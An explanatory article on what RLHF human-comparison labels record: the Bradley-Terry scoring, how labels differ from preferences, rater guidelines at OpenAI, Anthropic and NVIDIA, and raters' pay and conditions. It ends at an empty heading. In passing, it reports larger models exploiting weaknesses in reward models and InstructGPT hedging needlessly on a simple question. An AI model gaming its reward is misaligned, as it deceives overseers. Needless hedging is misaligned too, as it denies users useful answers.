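# What Human Feedback Data in RLHF Records, and How It Differs from Human Preferences

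## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's comparisons of their outputs. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these picks to train a second model that scores answers, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on programs that summarize text. It is now a standard part of building chat assistants.

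Papers and companies usually call these choices "human preferences". Whether the name fits is an empirical question, because a choice also depends on the instructions, the time and pay offered, the appearance of the two answers and the wording of the question.

### From prompt to fine-tuned model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of documents to predict each next word or piece of a word. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, with whatever biases they contain, but unreliable at answering questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls this model a "document generator". Developers then turn it into an assistant in a second phase called post-training, which includes RLHF.

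The best-known account of the method is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how the company hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and used their work to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts) to imitate those answers. The contractors then compared answers written by the model. Suppose a user asks, "How do I tell my landlord that I am moving out early?"

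1. The developer takes this prompt, the text that a user sends, from a collection. Most of OpenAI's came from customers trying out earlier models on its website, and contractors wrote some of the rest.
2. The model writes two or more answers. It chooses words partly at random, so one prompt yields different texts. Say that answer A is a polite letter, ready to send, and answer B is a short warning to read the termination clause of the lease first.
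3. A rater reads the prompt and both answers and marks one as better. (Papers also say annotator, labeler or crowdworker.) The recorded result is the label.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the labels. This model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, the score. OpenAI's set of comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts.
5. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward whatever scores higher. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels attached.

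In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) includes an extra step for cases where several raters have judged the same answers. The developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote, before training the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. Almost every question about the labels still applies to these methods.

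The human part ends with step 3. Anything the rater hesitated over or misread affects training only through the label, which holds little information. Some interfaces ask for more detail. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no midpoint, and a five-point scale that allows a tie. But almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a rater who barely leaned toward the letter and a rater who found the lease warning useless leave the same record. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

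The method still worked. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than to human values in general.

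### From choices to scores

Labels are choices and a reward model gives out numbers, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. Then

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

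The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 5 against 4 gives the same prediction as 1 against 0. The formula gives 50% for equal scores, 1/(1 + 0.368) or 73% for a difference of 1, 88% for a difference of 2, and 95% for a difference of 3.

Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the known choices and searching for the scores that make them most probable. Suppose 100 raters judged the landlord answers and 73 chose the letter, answer A. If the current difference in scores is 1, each label for A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. Each label for B pushes them together with a force of 0.73. Since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, the pushes cancel and the difference stays at 1. Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for one pair. They often have only one, so training has to combine evidence from similar pairs, but it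 still aims for the same balance.

The reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging, so it can only treat the choices of the 27 people who picked the lease warning as chance.

### Three populations behind one number

A 73% share for the letter may come from chance in each person's choice. In a lukewarm population, everybody leans weakly toward the letter, and any one of them, asked many times, would pick it 73% of the time. The same share can come from a divided population, in which 73% firmly want the letter and 27% firmly want the lease warning, so nobody's answer varies. It can also come from a partly indifferent population, in which 46% want the letter and the other 54% have no view and flip a coin. Half of the indifferent people pick the letter, which adds 27 points to the 46.

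All three give the developer the same 73%. If each rater labels the pair once and the labels don't identify the raters, the three datasets are statistically identical, and a reward model trained on any of them will learn a score difference of 1.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that, in general, anonymous forced choices determine only the net lean, which is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B (0.46 in this example). These choices do not determine how much of the disagreement is lasting disagreement between people, or how many people had no preference to begin with. With a split of 73 to 27, the share without a preference could be anything from zero to 54%. More labels of the same kind do not help, because if two populations have the same split, any statistical test that uses only these labels to tell them apart will be wrong at least half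 the time about one of them.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) arrives at a similar limit by another route. Without information about which rater gave which label, no M-estimator can reliably recover how much preferences vary between people. (M-estimators are the broad family of methods that fit a model by minimizing an average error, and ordinary reward-model training is one of them.)

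Researchers could distinguish the populations by asking the same rater again and by letting raters decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues' formulas give these values for the landlord question.

| Population | Labels for A | Two different raters disagree | One rater contradicts an earlier label | Raters who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 73% | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| Divided | 73% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
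| Partly indifferent | 73% | 39% | 27% | 54% |

The table simplifies real behavior by assuming that raters' memory of their first answer doesn't affect their second, and that people with weak preferences never choose "about the same", which some surely would. The paper's experiments also used synthetic data built to match the proofs. The result establishes a point of logic, but researchers have to measure which population a real dataset resembles.

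Raters with no opinion may well pick the longer answer, or the one on the left, rather than flip a coin. Suppose that the letter is the longer text, that 73% of raters have no opinion and go by length, and that the remaining 27% firmly want the lease warning. The labels again favor the letter by 73 to 27, even though every rater with an opinion prefers the warning.

These populations call for different treatment. If raters are lukewarm, a developer can reasonably treat the labels for B as noise and train toward the letter. If the population is divided, a model that identifies which kind of user it is talking to would do better, since a single winner always leaves 27% with the answer they like less. If indifference is widespread, it makes sense to collect better evidence or accept that the pair provides little information.

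### What the word "preference" takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the assumptions that stand behind the usual name for these labels:

- the rater has a preference between the answers;
- the task captures that preference;
- where raters disagree, combining their labels recovers the true signal.

Most raters in the partly indifferent group have no preference for a label to capture. The divided raters all have one, and the task captures it, but a single score doesn't show that they form two camps. A task can also miss a preference that exists. If raters are asked which answer is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on, so they are answering three different questions.

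Labels do sometimes record preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold fairly well where raters share an understanding of the criterion, already have settled views, and use an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a plainly good and a plainly bad answer should meet these conditions. They also grant that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it is defensible. They worry about contested and value-laden questions, where survey researchers have long found that some people answer without having an opinion (non-attitudes) or form a judgment only when asked (constructed preferences).

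Part of the confusion comes from using the word "preference" for a choice, a judgment against a criterion, and a stable preference. A choice is an event, such as a rater clicking on A. A judgment against a criterion is a finding that A does better by some standard, which the rater may not share. A stable preference is a ranking that the person held before anyone asked and would express again if asked equivalent questions. Economists have argued for decades about how far choices differ from stable preferences, and Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choice and preference are different things.

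Suppose a rater would much rather receive answer A, the ready-made letter, but her instructions tell her to favor answers that flag legal risk, so she marks B, the lease warning. Her choice and her judgment are both B, and her preference for A appears nowhere in the data. Coyne shows how much the wording of the task can change a rater's role. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" has to interpret somebody else's standard. A request to say simply which output she prefers need not be a request for evidence about anything, and can be understood as giving her a say in how the system behaves. In both cases she clicks on one of two answers, and the training formula treats the clicks alike.

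### Human comparisons in 2026

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, its reward came entirely from human comparisons. Today, rewards also come from automatic checks and the judgments of other AI models.

When a task has a right answer, an automatic check can supply the reward. A program compares the solution of a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs code against tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. When no such check exists, developers can use AI feedback, in which a language model reads the two answers and picks one in place of a human rater. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the probability that a human would choose A with the probability that an AI judge would, which costs much less but includes the judge's own biases. A newer variant uses a rubric, a list of explicit criteria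 for quality. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that an AI judge assesses each criterion and the developer combines the results into one reward.

According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA ran RLHF and verifiable rewards in the same training stage, sending each sample to the matching checker or reward model. It then trained a specialist "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final model learned from several such specialists. The alignment teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first round of that process and 30% in the second.

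NVIDIA's reward models have also changed since 2022. They are now generative, meaning they write out reasoning about two answers before scoring them. The version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) can judge by stated principles or by general helpfulness. NVIDIA made it larger because bigger language models had become better at exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models. The training data still includes human labels. For a related model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists three sources of RLHF data: the human-labeled set HelpSteer3, a subset of the votes cast by visitors to the model-comparison site Arena, and some synthetic safety examples.

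The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved further from the original design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company gave up conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also serves as a generative judge that scores answers using rubrics. DeepSeek still used human annotations, but only what it calls a "minimal set". A small set of labels that helps shape a judge may still matter a good deal, because the judge applies what it learned to every answer it scores.

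Outsiders can't easily tell how far other companies have moved in either direction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Lambert, who has bought human preference data, writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He adds that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Commercial terms are one reason, since a small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars and the default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

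Most labels in the public datasets come from AI models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, examined four open datasets that developers have used in post-training. AI models labeled the two larger ones, UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and the Tülu 3 mixture (270,000), while people labeled HelpSteer2 (7,000) and HelpSteer3 (22,000). These four are not all the public datasets, but Lambert counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of its kind.

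Even published work often leaves out the information needed to judge the labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections didn't report how often raters agreed with one another. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, partly because the index had changed its indicators and added companies. The indicators now cover the instructions a developer gives to the people who produce its data, where those people live and how it pays them. Lambert notes that labs normally don't release these instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and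 the copy now in circulation is one Lambert recovered.

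## What raters are told to prefer

The InstructGPT paper includes an excerpt from its guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters what counts as a better answer. OpenAI asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. When the three qualities conflicted, raters were to put truth and harmlessness first in most cases. They could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the subject wasn't "high stakes", such as loans, therapy, or medical and legal advice.

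Those rules applied to the final evaluation of the model. When OpenAI collected training data for the same project, it had raters put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truth and harmlessness first would have forced hard decisions about when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

The change of order could reverse the label on the landlord question. If helpfulness comes first, a rater has good reason to choose the letter, because it does what the user asked. If harmlessness comes first, she could well choose the lease warning, because the question touches on legal advice and a tenant who sends the letter before reading the lease may lose money.

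### Two pipelines from 2022

OpenAI screened candidates before hiring them as raters. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. On the first two tasks, OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers' labels. It trained the raters it hired, who could ask the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI also revised guidelines that proved confusing or inconsistent during the project.

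Ouyang and colleagues counted themselves among the people whose preferences shaped the model because they had written the guidelines and settled the edge cases. They added that the raters' choices also depended on being paid for the work and on who was giving the instructions.

The screening probably did not produce the paper's main result. A second group of raters, who had not taken the screening test and contributed no training data, favored InstructGPT over GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. But the gap between the two models was wide, so this check could have missed differences in how the groups judged outputs closer in quality.

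Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model tends to hedge like this partly because they told raters to reward "epistemic humility", the admission of uncertainty, and the reward model learned to reward it too. They did not test this explanation.

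A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a looser approach, in which the researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They chose which raters to keep by reading the raters' conversations with the model and judging how sophisticated and varied these were. They did not select raters for agreement with the researchers, which they later measured at only about 63%.

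The two companies differed less than this suggests. Anthropic also gave raters a page of detailed instructions with worked examples. One example was a made-up flight price, which Anthropic called a "terrible response" that raters should never reward. Anthropic told raters to distrust web links and to expect politeness, and it discussed difficult cases over Slack with a select group of about 30 workers. Raters therefore used their "own intuitions" with a fair amount of coaching. The coaching did not always work. Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred answers containing links that led nowhere.

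Anthropic reversed the question for its harmlessness data. Raters tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and then marked the *more harmful* of two answers, so training had to treat the unmarked answer as the better one. The raters were applying an assigned criterion, not choosing the answer they wanted to receive. Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on one of its two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. The datasets differed in their conversations as well as the question, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, but it does mean that the answer that won on one criterion tended to lose on the other.

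Anthropic also let undecided raters click near the middle of the scale, and it excluded the comparisons with the weakest preference grade from its data. This removes some of the random answers that a forced choice would otherwise add.

### A set of guidelines in full

NVIDIA published a much longer set of instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, working for two data vendors, used them to make about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters judged each pair.

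A rater first decides whether to judge the pair at all. She flags and skips any task that contains private personal data, needs knowledge of events after July 2024, calls for an answer of more than 2,000 words, or asks for unsafe content. She does this whatever the user's purpose, even if a novelist wants the ingredients for a fictional hero's makeshift bomb. She also skips requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the landlord question might never receive a label. A reward model trained only on this dataset would have to score such answers by generalizing from other subjects.

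If the task passes, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five axes:

- correctness and completeness;
- coherence and clarity;
- simple or complex language;
- succinctness or verbosity;
- overall helpfulness.

The two axes for language and length describe an answer without grading it, so a 5 for verbosity is no better than a 1.

The rater then ranks the pair, mainly by overall helpfulness, then by correctness, and then by clarity. Within correctness, following the request counts more than factual accuracy. NVIDIA illustrates how to weigh errors with a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. The rater should prefer the first, even though it has more mistakes, because it correctly answers what the user asked.

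Raters are told that length and complexity should normally have no direct effect on the ranking, but that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they consider tied. Without this rule, an undecided rater might choose the longer one. In either case, the dataset records a preference she didn't have, and if several undecided raters follow the rule, they will appear to agree that the shorter answer is better.

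Raters can use the grade "slightly better" for minor differences and personal preference. For the stronger grades, NVIDIA expects a clear advantage, such as one answer following all the instructions when the other doesn't.

Finally, the rater explains her ranking in 10 to 50 words. The explanation has to open with a set formula and avoid vague statements and phrases such as "I think that". A rater who just liked one story more has to write down some other reason.

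NVIDIA then filters the labels. It drops a pair if any rater marked neither answer as valid. For each remaining pair, it keeps the three labels closest to one another. If those three differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, it discards the pair because it considers the task too subjective or thinks raters missed something important. Suppose five raters compare two stories, and three call the first "better" while two call the second "better". The filter keeps the three matching labels, so the pair enters the dataset as unanimous.

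The results show some traces of the instructions. NVIDIA told raters of computer code to check whether it contained enough explanatory comments, and 38% of their written explanations used words about length or detail, compared with 31% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues think the guidelines probably caused this difference. They also noticed that raters at one vendor, Scale AI, gave mostly firm judgments, while raters at the other, Translated, gave judgments closer to a tie. The vendors may have trained people differently, but Translated's prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

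NVIDIA also included a condensed form of the guidelines in the prompt when it trained one version of its reward model to predict the raters' scores.

Other projects have asked raters to set aside their moral views. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which deals with models that handle both images and text, tells raters to ignore safety concerns and moral responsibility when scoring helpfulness, presumably so that safety can be scored separately. A rater who finds a request repellent is still supposed to give a full answer a high score for helpfulness.

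OpenAI and Anthropic answered their raters' questions. However, a survey-methods course by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) lists it as common practice for raters to receive a PDF and start work at once, with no feedback and no chance to ask questions.

### What the guidelines leave open

No set of rules settles every pair. OpenAI ended its list of trade-offs by telling raters to use their best judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare this latitude to a judge's discretion and try to measure it in two public safety datasets: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

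They borrowed 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", from an earlier project on writing rules for chatbots. OpenAI's model GPT-4o then took each pair of answers and judged, one principle at a time, which answer did better or whether there was no clear difference. There are three possible outcomes for a pair:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other.
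- *Conflict*: some principles favor one answer and some the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favors either.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. Where there was consensus, the human label still went against it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues' term for this, "arbitrariness", is too strong, because the 21 principles were not the raters' own instructions and neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it. The consensus also depended on GPT-4o's reading of the 21 principles. When GPT-4o picked an overall winner, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, whereas another language model, DeepSeek-V3, did so in 15.6% of cases on Anthropic's data. Some of the raters' 28.9% must therefore be disagreement with GPT-4o's reading, a limitation that Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

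*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets such labels as raters misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, but the raters were never given that text. The paper's conclusion that written principles can differ a good deal from the ones people enforce is still plausible, and Anthropic's trouble with dead links fits it.

Cases where principles conflict are more informative, because the label shows which principle prevailed. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight, using a formula of the same form as the Bradley-Terry model but with principles in place of answers. In Anthropic's data, the principles against conspiracy theories, against racism and sexism, and against cruelty had the highest weights. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" were near the bottom. This is roughly the order one would expect from people instructed to look for harm.

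The Peking data allows a better test of the instructions, because it has separate labels for general preference, helpfulness and safety. Buyl and colleagues compared two rankings of the principles by calculating the percentage of principle pairs that they put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed ones 100%, and two random rankings average 50%. The table compares several sources of labels with the raters' general preference labels.

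| Source of the ranking | Anthropic data | Peking data |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' helpfulness labels | no data | 26% |
| Raters' safety labels | no data | 32% |
| Llama and Mistral reward models, trained on the dataset | 14% and 21% | 16% and 16% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 28% | 36% |
| Llama and Mistral language models after RLHF | 71% and 44% | 52% and 48% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |

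Changing the criterion from general preference to safety reversed the order of about a third of the principle pairs, even though the prompts and answers stayed the same. Reward models trained on the labels matched the raters' priorities fairly closely, with some exceptions. For instance, the Mistral reward model gave much less weight to respect for non-Western views than the raters did.

The language models trained against those reward models did not end up with the same priorities. Llama's ranking was further from the raters' than a random one would be on average, and RLHF had barely moved it from the 69% it showed beforehand. But Buyl and colleagues measured this by asking each model to pick the better of two answers, and a small model may judge answers poorly without writing poor ones. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the models behave in conversation.

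Longer guidelines would not settle every comparison. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles covers more pairs but creates more conflicts between principles, and that narrowing the principles to reduce those conflicts leaves more pairs uncovered.

### The survey comparison

Survey researchers have also long had to choose whom to ask and how to word the question. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined these choices in OpenAI's technical reports, product documentation and system cards (the documents a company publishes about a new model) from 2017 onward. They describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because developers collect and combine people's judgments and, in doing so, decide what a model may say.

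Judged as surveys, current RLHF pipelines fall short of established standards for construct validity (whether a question measures what it is meant to measure), defining the population, combining answers, and interpreting the result. InstructGPT's hiring shows why the population matters. It resembled a poll that keeps only respondents who agreed with the pollster on three-quarters of a trial questionnaire, and a pollster could not publish the results of such a poll as public opinion.

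Viewed as a form of content moderation, these guidelines are hard for outsiders to scrutinize. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that the rules about acceptable behavior are embedded deep in these systems, and that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate how a finished model treats different values. Private guidelines also limit what outsiders can learn from a dataset. If short answers win more often than expected, someone who hasn't seen the guidelines can't tell whether raters like brevity or were following a rule to pick the shorter answer in a tie.

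### Following the guidelines as the job

A developer can reasonably answer that it pays raters to apply its guidelines, just as examiners are expected to mark essays to a common scheme rather than by their own literary tastes. A company is responsible for its product and has good reason not to let the tastes of 40 contractors decide how it behaves. Instructions may also improve the labels, for instance by requiring a rater to check a claim she would otherwise have believed. Coyne treats extending the designers' own judgment to new cases as one legitimate role for raters, and OpenAI's screening test makes sense for that role.

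This is a good defense of the practice, but it means that "human preferences" is the wrong name for the data. The better raters apply the developer's standard, the less their labels depend on what they themselves would like to receive. A developer can't defend the labels as a faithful application of its standard and also present them as independent evidence of what people want.

Guidelines that a developer writes with users in mind are a hypothesis about what users want. Most users surely do want clear and correct answers. For borderline cases, OpenAI advised raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which comes close to asking for a preference. But labels from raters instructed to follow the guidelines are poor evidence for the hypothesis. Choices that users make for themselves, without the guidelines, would be a better test.

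A stable preference should stay the same when the instructions change but the answers don't. Many labels would stay the same, especially where one answer is plainly bad, since raters would choose the same winner under almost any sensible guidelines. Where raters would choose different winners under OpenAI's training rules and its evaluation rules, the label is a judgment under a particular set of guidelines, and calling it a human preference is misleading. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the exact effect of different instructions on the data needed more study. The separate labels in the Peking dataset help measure this effect, but only for prompts about safety.

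## Time, pay and working conditions

A rater's time and pay partly determine how closely she follows her guidelines. Journalists, unions and lawyers have described hurried, insecure work at several companies that supply AI training data. Less of their evidence concerns people who compare answers, and claims about how working conditions affect raters' labels are mostly inference.

### Five cents and twenty seconds

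In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) are unusually specific about pay and time for a small evaluation. They hired three postgraduates to compare and score language model answers, paid them $0.05 per item, and expected each item to take 20 seconds on average.

At that pace, a rater finishes 180 items an hour and earns $9. If she reads 240 words a minute, she can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. In a comparison, that has to include the prompt and both answers, and it leaves her no time to think. Taking a full minute per item would cut her pay to $3 an hour.

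These postgraduates were not an AI laboratory's workforce, and Liu and colleagues used their labels to evaluate models, not to train them. The 20 seconds was also an expected time rather than a measured one. The results show how hard it is to detect haste in finished labels. For all four models tested, the raters called more ties than GPT-4 did on the same kind of comparison (24% against 11% for one model). Raters who had only skimmed two answers might well see no difference between them. But the answers may have been about equally good, and GPT-4 may have chosen between them on trivial differences. A second group of raters with more time would have helped to show which explanation was right.

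Other comparisons take much longer to read. In the general part of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues report an average of 2,545 characters per conversation and 1,734 per answer. The conversation and two answers come to roughly 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read once. The rater also has to write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer and briefly explain her ranking.

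### Working against the clock

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), is the fullest recent account of such work in the United States. It combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.

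For 69% of the workers, the employer set an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described projects that allowed about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker earned nothing for it. The worker didn't name a client, so the complaint can't be tied to NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, although Scale AI supplied most of its raters. A HelpSteer3 rater given five minutes would have less than one minute left after reading.

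The survey probably overstates how common these problems are. The union tested the questions on its own members and distributed the survey through social media and worker networks, which tend to reach people with grievances. Respondents also held many kinds of jobs, including content moderation and search rating, so the percentages don't describe raters in particular.

Google's raters are a closer match. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes about 1,400 of them at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. They grade and rewrite AI answers, among other tasks. Generalists start at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or doctorate, get $20 or more for the same kind of work. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025. An interviewee who worked on Google projects through another contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity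 that she checked facts all day, with five minutes per task and close monitoring of her speed. Raters of Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

Raters also judge answers on subjects they don't know. In the union survey, 46% of workers said that at least several times a week they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialized answers when they lacked the expertise. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can't follow the chemistry in an answer can still judge whether the answer reads clearly. But if she labels it on that basis, the reward model is trained on her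 label with no indication that she didn't check the chemistry.

Accuracy targets may matter as much as time limits. A GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. Fraizer adds that GlobalLogic barred content moderators with the same target from asking one another too many questions, whereas OpenAI had given its InstructGPT raters a chat room for asking questions. An accuracy target makes sense when a task has a right answer, but on a matter of taste a rater can meet it only by predicting what the checker will accept. The former Outlier worker complained that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". Only 14% of the surveyed workers found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had experienced a suspension. Workers who are unsure of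 the standards and could be suspended have a reason to choose the label they expect the checker to accept over the one they believe is right.

### Outlier, Surge AI and the courts

Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to Reuters reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI in four countries. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A research collective found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. No regulator had established wrongdoing by early November (Popular AI, *The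 people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026).

If the complaints describe the tracking correctly, Scale AI has a detailed record of how long raters look at each answer and when they hesitate. Outside researchers would need this evidence to study how working conditions affect labels.

Lawsuits have focused on pay. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) summarizes a complaint by a former worker on Outlier, a platform whose tasks included evaluating answers to prompts. The worker alleges that Scale AI advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payments. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified workers as independent contractors, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The company denied liability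 and settled before the claims went to trial. In May 2025, Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers, filed a similar suit against Scale AI's competitor Surge AI, alleging among other things that the company didn't pay for training time.

### Who actually compares answers

The best-known story about the people behind ChatGPT is *Time*'s 2023 finding that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour. According to Fraizer's summary, the contractors' job was to identify violent and abusive content. Such labels are useful for building a filter, but they don't record a choice between two answers. The case is therefore important evidence about how the industry treats workers, but not about the working conditions of people who produce preference data.

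Other workers describe tasks closer to the comparisons used in RLHF. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker who spent about five hours a day for three days on Outlier, where the task was to analyze, validate and compare two answers. A rater at the contractor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about comparing search results from two versions of Google's algorithm side by side. The format is the same as in RLHF, but the choice is between lists of web pages. GlobalLogic's raters do judge chatbot answers, though much of what Fraizer describes is grading and rewriting, not choosing between two answers.

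The same companies often run all these kinds of work, with similar contracts and timers, so many people who compare answers probably work under the conditions described above. There is no public information on how many do, or on which developers' datasets they worked on.

### The turn to paid experts

Older studies of crowdwork describe a poorer and less specialized workforce. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) logged 40,903 tasks by 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The median wage was $3.76 an hour, even before counting unpaid time spent on things like looking for tasks.

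AI companies now also pay professionals for their time. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA required raters of science questions to have a relevant degree and raters of code to have worked in software engineering. Translated, the vendor for other languages, says its active raters earn at least their local minimum wage. Scale AI says it sets pay by project, skill and local living costs. Neither company gives figures. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised hourly rates for US-based work in law, medicine and finance that ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at Surge AI. Actual hourly earnings may be much lower once unpaid tests and waiting are counted.

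The work has changed along with the people who do it. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) includes the account of a laid-off content marketer who uses the pseudonym Katya. The recruiting company Mercor put her on a project whose workers wrote prompts, model answers and long lists of criteria for judging an answer. Each task took several hours. Developers can use such criteria as rubrics, so an expert's standard may shape many AI judgments without the expert comparing any answers.

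Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good, but the project paused after two days and was then canceled. Her next job was to score chatbot conversations on qualities such as tone. She received the offer on a Sunday evening, had an introductory call 45 minutes after signing it, and worked until she had to sleep.

### How conditions might change a label

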